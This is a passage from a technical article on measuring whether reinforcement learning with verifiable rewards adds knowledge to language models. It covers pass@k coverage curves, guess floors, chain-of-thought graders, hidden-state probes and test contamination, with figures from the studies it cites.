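where π is a token's probability, A is its advantage (how much better than average it does), and the sum runs over all other tokens u. Because of the factor π(v) in front, a very rare token hardly moves, however good it is. In the first stage, training therefore strengthens good tokens that are already common, and coverage may shrink. Once a common token is close to certain, the factor 1 − π(v) stops its growth. A rarer and better token can then gain ground whenever the model happens to sample it.

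The second stage works only if the rare token leads to a higher average reward than the common one. If both always led to a right answer, the reward would be 1 in either case and would not push training toward either token. The account makes more sense for intermediate steps, where a common step might lead to a right answer half the time and a rare one nearly always.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems and measured coverage up to k = 256. On AIME 2025, the base model and the GRPO-trained model both solved 14 of the 30 questions. A variant that kept only the updates from below-average rollouts solved 20. This supports their advice to avoid reinforcing common answers too strongly, but it doesn't show that ordinary training eventually reaches a stage where it expands coverage.

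Studies that tracked coverage through training found the opposite order. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the base model ProRL also used, with DAPO for 300 steps and tested it every 30. On an olympiad benchmark at k = 256, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained five and lost 61 by step 300. Those runs were short, so coverage might have recovered with more training. But ProRL trained for thousands of steps and still lost more questions than it gained.

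Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a more convincing reconciliation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. Some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but a larger number of questions stopped being solvable as training continued. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

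Their explanation is that most updates go to questions that already count as solved under pass@256. If one of eight rollouts is right, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that question can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it does change the shared weights, which can make rare solutions to other questions too unlikely to appear in 256 samples. There are exceptions, since a question with a success rate of 0.5% will occasionally produce a right answer in eight tries. But Chen and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the potential gain in pass@256 per update is in questions with no right answer among the eight.

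One experiment updated the model only on questions where all eight rollouts had failed. Such a group contributes nothing under standard GRPO, so each wrong answer instead received a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of all eight and leaves more for other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on questions with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes. Average coverage can therefore fall even when there are real gains on individual questions.

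Grading is another source of disagreement. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at k = 256 and the same temperature. Their results on the olympiad benchmark are within a point of each other, at about 78%, but on Minerva Chen and colleagues report 81% and Wu and colleagues report 63%. Grading probably explains most of this difference, because Chen and colleagues accept a response if any boxed expression in it is right, and they note that this rule helps especially on Minerva. The 18-point gap is larger than most of the training effects in dispute.

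### Adding a teacher

The largest expansion comes from a curriculum that uses teacher-written solutions as well as verdicts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models with seven or eight billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They began each of three rounds by sampling 256 answers to every training problem to measure how many attempts the current model needed. They then picked about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, half of them just beyond it, and trained the model on the teacher's solutions. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

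The curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 (500 competition problems) 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base model failed to solve a question in 256 attempts. The curriculum solved 226 of these, which would leave 312 unsolved. The actual total after training was 350, so about 38 questions that the base models had solved must have become unsolved. The curriculum therefore gained nearly six questions for every one it lost, whereas ProRL lost more than three for every one it gained.

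The teacher's solutions make it harder to tell where the knowledge came from. About 20 solutions per round is far less text than ordinary distillation uses, but unlike verdicts, they are complete examples of how to reason. To separate their effect from that of the reinforcement learning, one would have to train on the same solutions alone.

Some of the base models also scored surprisingly low. The curriculum study put Qwen2.5-7B at 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 15.2%. A length limit or an unfamiliar answer format may have lowered these scores, in which case some of the 226 gains came from learning to finish an answer properly.

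### What a crossing shows

If the base model's pass@k curve meets or passes the guided model's, and the base model solves nearly all the same questions, then sampling could already reach those answers before the guidance, and the verifier didn't have to supply them. This is true of most questions that models trained with standard RLVR solve in mathematics and programming, given a few hundred training steps and k in the hundreds.

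A crossing doesn't show that the base model knew the answers in any stronger sense than sometimes producing them. Picking out the one correct attempt among 256 takes eight bits of information, which the answer key supplies in these experiments. After training, the model gives the right answer more often without the key, so it now has a preference that it lacked before. Coverage also counts only final answers, so the base model may reach the same answer as the trained model by different reasoning.

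If the guided model's curve stays above the base model's, the guided model can solve problems that the base model can't at that sampling budget, but the knowledge it gained need not have come from the verifier. In the curriculum study, it may have come from the teacher. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with failed questions, the verifier returned only rejections of wrong answers to training problems. Those rejections can't have contained solutions to the test problems, so the model must have built those solutions from knowledge it already had.

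## When does a coverage curve mislead?

A model can reach high coverage without knowing anything about the subject. If each guess is right with probability g, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is

1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

The guess floor is the coverage that random guessing reaches with a given number of attempts. On questions with four options, guessing uniformly at random reaches 99% coverage with 16 attempts. Answers on the AIME competition are integers from 0 to 999, so random guessing reaches 0.1% with one attempt, 12% with 128 and 64% with 1,024.

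The last figure raises doubts about the best-known crossing. With 1,024 attempts per question, Yue and colleagues' base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, and a uniform guesser would get about 19 right. If the model guessed uniformly whenever it was stuck, a score of 23 would imply that it could solve only 10 or 11 without guessing.

Models don't seem to guess uniformly, though. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) counted the different final answers that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave to mathematics problems. It gave an average of 18 per problem in 256 attempts, whereas a uniform guesser choosing among a thousand integers would give about 226. Eighteen arbitrary integers from that range would include the right one less than 2% of the time. Answers probably vary more on hard problems, but the uniform model still seems to greatly overestimate how often a model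 like this one would succeed by guessing. Yue and colleagues' hand checks of rare successes support the same conclusion. After GRPO training, the number of different answers fell to about four, so guessing adds more to the base model's curve than to the trained model's.

Open-ended factual questions have no list of options, but an experimenter can estimate g from how often the model gives the same answer to similar questions where that answer is wrong. If Gemma also answered "Volvo" to 1.2% of questions about buses that Volvo did not make, its 1.2% on the B58 question would not be evidence of memory.

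Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found an extreme case in a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage with 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly among those 30 answers would reach 99% with 136. They propose supplementing pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They also prove that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.45%.

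Cover@τ is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least a fraction τ of the time. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model succeeded at least 20% of the time on 15% of the questions and at least 80% of the time on only 1%. For a GRPO-trained version, the figures were 23% and 12%. Cover@τ measures reliability well, but it can't separate guessing from weak memory. The 1.2% for "Volvo" would fail a threshold of 2.5% even if it came from memory.

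### Requiring correct reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a second check is possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the final answer is right and a grading model approves the chain of thought (CoT). It uses the usual pass@k estimator, with c as the number of attempts that pass both tests.

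One AIME 2024 problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B's solution wrongly treated the rhombus as a square but still reached the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this as a success, but CoT-pass@k is meant to exclude it.

The grader was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters. Wen and colleagues prompted it to go through each solution step by step, list any calculation errors, invalid inferences, misused concepts or missing steps, and finish with yes or no. It graded each solution three times. They calculated separate results for solutions it approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times, and checked some difficult cases by hand.

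Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B at up to 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up under pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-pass@k at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found approved solutions within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. The version of the paper published in 2026 extends the claim to programming.

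Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward that ignores the reasoning could improve it. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, it gets an above-average reward, and GRPO makes it more common. They acknowledge that this explanation fails where a model's bad habit happens to give right answers.

The result depends on whether the grader detects bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested the same grader and two larger ones in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and damaged each in four ways. The table gives the percentage that each grader accepted by majority.

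| Version of the solution | Original 8B grader | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed midway | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 62 | 54 | 25 |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any grader. The larger graders rejected most wrong final answers, but they rejected fewer when the same wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

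Wen and colleagues expected repeated grading to reduce errors exponentially, which requires the errors to be independent. When three approvals were required, the original grader accepted 36% of the unedited solutions and 42% of those with a changed number. In a related test, Mittal and Arike (2026, *C2-Faith*) deleted steps from chains of reasoning, and all three of their judges overrated how complete the remainder was.

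Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the altered numbers, so some of the changes may have been harmless. The graders also reject some correct answers. Requiring Qwen3.6's approval lowered pass@64 by 19.7 points on average for the older Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for newer ones. Mistaking a rhombus for a square may be easier to spot than one wrong digit. The gap that Wen and colleagues found probably reflects, in part, a real difference in reasoning, but the grader may also have preferred the trained model's style, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

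### What zero hits can hide

Coverage can also understate a model's knowledge. A model that never gives the right answer in 128 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 2.3% per attempt, the upper bound at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − p)¹²⁸ = 0.05. For n attempts the bound is roughly 3/n.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in 0.5% of samples before training. A test with 128 samples misses that answer 53% of the time. Training that generates 800 rollouts for the same question, say 32 in each of 25 passes, finds it at least once 98% of the time, even if the rate never rises. Rewarding the answer then makes it more common. If the 128 samples had missed it, an experimenter who relied on them would conclude that the verifier had supplied a missing fact, when the generator had produced the answer and the verifier had only marked it correct.

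Training budgets are often smaller than that. Yang and colleagues tested factual questions with 128 samples each, but their training used only 40 rollouts per question, five in each of eight passes. A correct answer that the model gives 0.5% of the time has only an 18% chance of appearing in 40 rollouts. The total across questions also matters, because all the questions train the same weights. About 1,800 of every 10,000 training questions got no correct answers in the test, and these received 72,000 rollouts. If their average success rate was 0.1%, training still rewarded at least about 72 correct answers.

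Chance also affects lists of questions that a model gained or lost through training. On questions with a success rate of 0.5%, two runs of 128 attempts by the same untrained model would disagree about half the time, with a quarter of the questions solved only in the first run and a quarter only in the second. Counts of gains and losses therefore need to be compared with the counts from two runs of the base model. To avoid a related problem, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses one batch of base-model answers to sort questions by difficulty and a separate batch to measure coverage. With a single batch, a question selected because the base model solved it once would automatically count as solved by the base model, and a fresh sample from any model would tend to look worse.

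Standard error bars don't reveal the problem. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that ordinary bootstrap and Student intervals can shrink to zero width when every observation is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a Bayesian alternative that estimates a probability distribution for each question's success rate and uses it to calculate error bars for pass@k. An interval for the whole test also requires assumptions about how success rates vary between questions.

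Extrapolating the curve doesn't help either. Chen Yang compares success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% per attempt. At either rate, 256 attempts usually produce no right answer. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 98% at the first rate and 4% at the second.

### Sampling, prompts and judges

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) reports that the temperature with the best coverage often rises with the number of attempts, because more attempts leave more room for exploration. A model may also solve different questions at different temperatures, so *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives each question its own temperature profile and allows attempts at several temperatures. Suppose a model solves one question 20% of the time at a low temperature and never at a high one, and the reverse is true for a second question. Ten attempts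 per question at either temperature give an average coverage of 45%, while five at each give 67%. Whether two models' coverage curves cross may therefore depend on the temperature chosen, although raising the trained model's temperature did not close the gap that Yue and colleagues found.

Another sampling setting, top-p, can make an answer impossible. With top-p at 0.95, the model chooses each token from only the most likely ones, which together hold 95% of the probability. If the right answer needs a token outside that group, no number of attempts will produce it. Chen Yang checked this for 22 problems that the base model had solved and ProRL had not. ProRL still failed to solve 13 of them in 4,352 attempts, 2,048 of which used no cutoff.

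Changing the prompt can have a small effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's factual recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, while accuracy on MATH fell for three models. The answer format can have a much larger effect, as in ProRL's logic puzzles.

Letting a model reason has a larger effect on factual coverage. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues measured this coverage at up to 100 attempts, and reasoning increased it for every model and dataset they tested. The gap often widened with more attempts. A base model that must answer immediately may therefore appear to lack facts that it could recall by reasoning. But reasoning could also raise the score by making the guesses more varied or by letting the model derive the answer, as *Empty Shelves or Lost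 Keys?* (2026) notes. A comparison should therefore let both models reason or neither.

A lenient judge raises coverage the same way guessing does. If each wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of being accepted, a model that is always wrong reaches 72% coverage at k = 128. Showing the judge the reasoning can make it more lenient. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 63.8% of answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it, though the error rates imply that only about 36% were right.

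The judge that Yang and colleagues used had the true answers and did much better. In a check of 200 outputs, it accepted none that human annotators rejected. But only 80 of those outputs were wrong, so the check alone can't rule out a false-positive rate of 3.7%. At that rate, false positives alone would produce 99% coverage at k = 128 if the errors were independent. It is more reassuring that the judge rejected all 128 answers on many questions, which would almost never happen at such a rate.

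The same judge also rejected 11 of 56 correct answers before training but only 5 of 64 afterwards. If true accuracy had not changed, that difference would have raised measured accuracy by about 15% in relative terms. The reported average gain was about 27%, so the difference could explain part of it, but the samples are small and the difference may be due to chance.

### A few questions and unequal token limits

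At large k, most problems count as solved for both models, and a small number determine which curve is higher. Chen Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR-trained model, with its base model on 1,060 competition problems. The trained model was 7.6 points ahead with one attempt per problem and 2.0 points behind with 128. The gap at 128 attempts came from 45 problems: 33 that only the base model solved and 12 that only the trained model solved.

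With those 33 problems removed, the curves no longer cross. This is partly because they are, by definition, the problems the trained model lost, but the curves still cross when the 33 hardest problems that the base model solved are removed instead. On the lost problems, more than half of the trained model's answers were a single repeated wrong answer. The average loss therefore came from a small group of problems on which training had reinforced a mistake.

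To establish a crossing, Chen Yang computes a confidence band for the entire difference curve and requires the band to lie above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one. DeepScaleR and ProRL passed this test on the 1,060 problems, while two 7B models showed no clear loss. Chen Yang also tested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, but only the 7B model's crossing passed the test, and narrowly. Failing the test is weak evidence against a crossing, because small differences are hard to detect with 1,000 problems. Adding problems improves detection more than adding attempts. In a simulation with the total fixed at about a million answers, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each detected a loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each.

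Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a token limit can cut off one model more often than the other. Chen Yang varied the limit for DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems. At about 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. They crossed at 16,000, though chance could not be excluded, and at 32,000 the crossing was statistically clear. The shorter limit had hidden the crossing by cutting off more of the base model's answers.

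The bias can also go the other way. On programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model on the first try with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, which cut off 61% to 82% of their answers and half of the base model's, both did worse than the base model at every k up to 64.

Taşaltı and colleagues found an even larger effect on AIME 2026. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, turning on reasoning reduced pass@64 on the English problems from 91.7% to 40.0%, because most answers ran out of tokens. Raising the limit to about 65,000 tokens increased pass@64 to 96.7%.

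### What a coverage report should state

A report should show the guess floor next to the coverage curve and state how many different answers the model gave per question. It should also give the number of test samples per question, the number of training rollouts per question and the total number of rollouts, so that readers can judge whether training could have found answers that the test missed. Both models need the same prompt, reasoning mode and judge, and a token limit high enough that few answers are cut off.

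Each question needs its own confidence interval for its success rate. On AIME, zero hits in 1,024 attempts are compatible with success rates up to 0.29%. One hit gives a 95% interval from about 0.002% to 0.54%. Because that interval includes the 0.1% expected from uniform guessing, a single success is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

A reasoning check should report how often the grader accepts deliberately damaged solutions, as Taşaltı and colleagues recommend. Short factual answers contain no reasoning to check, but the experimenter can reword the question and see whether the right answer still appears more often than it would by guessing.

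## Could the base model recognise an answer it never gives?

A coverage curve counts only the answers a model writes, but a model may be able to recognise a right answer that repeated sampling never produces. If it can, the fact was probably in the generator before any verifier judged an answer. Three checks test for this kind of knowledge by using the base model, with its weights unchanged, to score a candidate answer to a question.

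### Scoring the candidates

The simplest score is the likelihood, the probability that the model would produce exactly this answer. The model gives each token a probability based on the question and the tokens before it, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower whether or not they are true. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the nth root of the likelihood of an answer with n tokens.

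Scores like these go into the pairwise measure of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use in *Inside-Out*. If A is the set of right answers to a question, W is the set of plausible wrong ones and S is the score, then

K = (number of pairs with S(right answer) > S(wrong answer)) / (|A| · |W|).

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording per question. A model has full knowledge of a fact if K = 1.

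Suppose we ask a model who wrote a certain novel. The author is Miriam Hale, and two of the five candidates name her.

| Candidate | Correct? | Tokens | Likelihood | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Reed | No | 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Hale | Yes | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Reed | No | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Miriam Hale | Yes | 3 | 0.027 | 0.30 |
| Ana Prior | No | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. By likelihood, "Hale" scores higher than "Reed" and "Ana Prior", while "Miriam Hale" scores higher than only "Ana Prior", so K is 3/6. After normalisation, "Miriam Hale" also scores higher than "Reed", and K rises to 4/6. The model would still answer "Jonas Reed" more often than anything else.

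Normalisation doesn't always help. On the B58 question, it moved the wrong answer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and lowered K from 3/8 to 2/8.

The second check asks the model to judge the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced the format, in which the prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was a poor estimate of how often answers were right. This matters less for K, which depends only on which answer scores higher.

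P(True) ranked five of the eight B58 pairs correctly. It gave 0.98 to "Volvo Buses", which Gemma had not produced once in a thousand samples, but it gave "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this mismatch by correlating a model's log-odds of producing an answer with its log-odds of rating that answer as true, across many candidates. A low correlation means that the answers a model tends to produce are not reliably the ones it rates as true.

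The third check uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes while processing the text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The weights come from training on answers labelled right or wrong. On the B58 question, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

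### The gap between hidden states and outputs

Gekhman and colleagues ran all three checks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model compare them with the answer key, and added the answer from the key if it had not appeared.

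The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's outputs, for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best output-based score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a gap of that size would put the probe at 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score in every case, so the models could confirm some answers they were unlikely to write.

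On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the true answer's likelihood was below 1%. All of these questions would count as failures on a coverage curve.

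The fewer wrong candidates a question has, the more easily chance could explain a correct ranking. The spouse questions had roughly 200 different candidates on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the true answer first. The B58 question had only six candidates, and a random ranking would get all eight of its pairs right one time in 15.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task from its labels instead of reading knowledge the model holds. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. No rule of language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them.

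Selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. But control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights.

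For factual questions, a more direct safeguard is to keep the tested facts out of the probe's training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions. Because a question about one spouse can reveal the answer to a question about the other, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question about spouses was the answer to a test question, and vice versa. The probe therefore can't have memorised the test answers from its training labels.

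The probe's training set contained only questions that the model answered correctly when it took the most probable token at each step. Each right answer was paired with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the set had also included questions whose answers the model didn't know, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

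Even when it is tested on held-out facts, a probe could still have learned what right answers typically look like. Some manufacturers and record labels, for example, are the right answer to many questions. The probe could also have learned to favour tidy names, because the right answers in training matched the answer key word for word, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. That preference would raise the scores of the never-sampled answers, which the researchers copied from the key. It probably can't explain the whole result, because many wrong candidates are tidy names too.

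A candidate-only control tests for this shortcut by giving the probe the answer without the question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used this control on logic problems in which Qwen3-0.6B judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe reached 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so the wording of the conclusion alone revealed a lot about whether it was valid. When the invalid conclusions used the same words in swapped roles, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, which is better evidence that the model had checked the logic.

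Invented facts are another control. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a valid probe should abstain on statements the model could not have learned. If a probe picked the "right" answer to questions about invented people more often than chance, it would have to be using some cue other than stored knowledge.

Comparing a probe with a model's yes-or-no replies can also make knowledge look hidden when it isn't. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic problems, half of which had valid conclusions, so its accuracy was 50%. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff between the two replies, accuracy rose to 81%. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem by comparing the probe with rankings by P(True), which don't depend on a cutoff.

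Alternatively, a probe may track what the model takes to be true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied right answers that a model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. For each of four models, Lu computed the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers in one domain (mathematics or film facts) and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected right ones, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

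*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests a reason. When a wrong answer comes from a strong association, as "BMW" seems to for the B58, the model can produce it through nearly the same internal computation as correct recall. Lu's sample contains only confident judgements, so it doesn't show how often probes are wrong on ordinary questions.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model. The probe in *Inside-Out* also outperformed P(True), so it wasn't just copying the model's stated judgement.

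The last control replaces the model's hidden states with another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Over all questions, probes using another model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes using the model's own. Much of the signal was therefore information contained in both models' hidden states, such as the difficulty of the question.

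On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. They had no advantage in mathematics. These probes predicted success without seeing an answer, whereas *Inside-Out* ranks candidate answers, but it could also use another model's hidden states as a control. If those ranked the candidates equally well, the ranking would not show that the generator held the fact.

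### Recovering facts with context and reasoning

Other experiments look for unexpressed facts without reading hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To decide whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers show it the source text up to the point where the answer would appear. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing fact. It does each task eight times with reasoning turned off. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right.

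The test for knowing a fact is stricter. Without the source text, the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions reverse the direction of the fact. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play its first show?" could be "Which band played its first show at that club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of them. Turning on reasoning in models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, but only 5–15% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve stored facts.

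Multiple-choice questions showed the same split between recognising and producing an answer. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list.

The two definitions exaggerate how much is lost, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model that reliably answers three of the four questions still counts as not knowing the fact. Some facts near the threshold would also "recover" by chance in a second run without reasoning, since a model that answers a question correctly half the time gets a majority right in only 36% of sets of eight. Encoded facts are probably closer to the threshold and would benefit more. A repeat run with reasoning off would show how much of the 40–65% is due to chance.

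In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning raised factual coverage for every model they tested, and nearly doubled it in some cases. They ran controlled experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out why.

The researchers first replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler contains no facts, yet first-try accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra computation, not just from switching to reasoning mode. Filler never raised accuracy as much as real reasoning did, and very long filler lowered it again.

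They then extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that directly linked an answer to the question. When they gave the remaining list back to the model with reasoning off, coverage rose well above the level reached with filler of the same length, and most of the gain from reasoning returned. All the facts on the list had come from the model itself. Some of the gain may still come from deriving answers, as with the tenth king of Nepal.

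Recalling facts incorrectly can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the first set of questions, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was wrong. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

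### A verifier built from the generator

A probe on the generator's hidden states can also act as a verifier. In *Inside-Out*, using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answers and 22.3% for picking the most likely answer. The probe's training labels covered none of the test facts, so the probe improved accuracy without adding any of those facts.

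An answer key used on the same samples would have reached 44.3%. The probe therefore achieved only about a tenth of the 23-point gain possible with an answer key. The rest of the gain includes lucky guesses as well as facts that the generator held but this probe failed to detect. A better probe might achieve more of the gain, so the generator's contribution could be more than a tenth.

When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. This isn't a practical method, because someone must already know the answer.

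*Thinking to Recall* includes a form of selection that does use outside knowledge. The generator wrote every answer, but a model that could search the web checked the facts recalled in the reasoning. Keeping only the reasoning in which every recalled fact was correct raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Keeping all reasoning that mentioned any facts, right or wrong, raised it to 30.2%, so about two thirds of the improvement required no fact-checking.

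## Had the generator already seen the test?

A coverage curve or a probe can show that an answer was in the generator before the guidance began, but not how it got there. Sometimes the model's training data included the test questions, their answers or close variants of them. This is called contamination, and it can make recall look like knowledge injection.

Suppose a web page with the solution to a test question appeared a few times in pretraining. The model has partly memorized the solution but, when asked in the usual format, gives it so rarely that 128 samples don't include it. Almost any later training that moves the model towards the style of that page can make it give the solution more often. The score then rises on a question that the base model seemed unable to answer, and experimenters credit the verifier. Holding the question out of their own training doesn't prevent this, because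 they can't keep it out of pretraining.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, produced this effect on purpose. They took four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models and continued pretraining two versions of each on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short programming tasks) near the start. That version's scores jumped at first, but by the end of pretraining the two versions scored almost the same. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both on clean questions, using either worked solutions or GRPO. The contaminated version pulled ahead again, by more than two points in nearly every comparison.

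After GRPO, the contaminated model also did slightly better on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. That could be real learning, but GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so it closely resembles the leaked material. HumanEval is better evidence, but the gaps are small, and the error bars leave out differences between training runs. Five copies of the leaked material is also a small number. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of contamination grows with the number of copies and partly fades with further training, though 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect much later.

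### Finishing a question from memory

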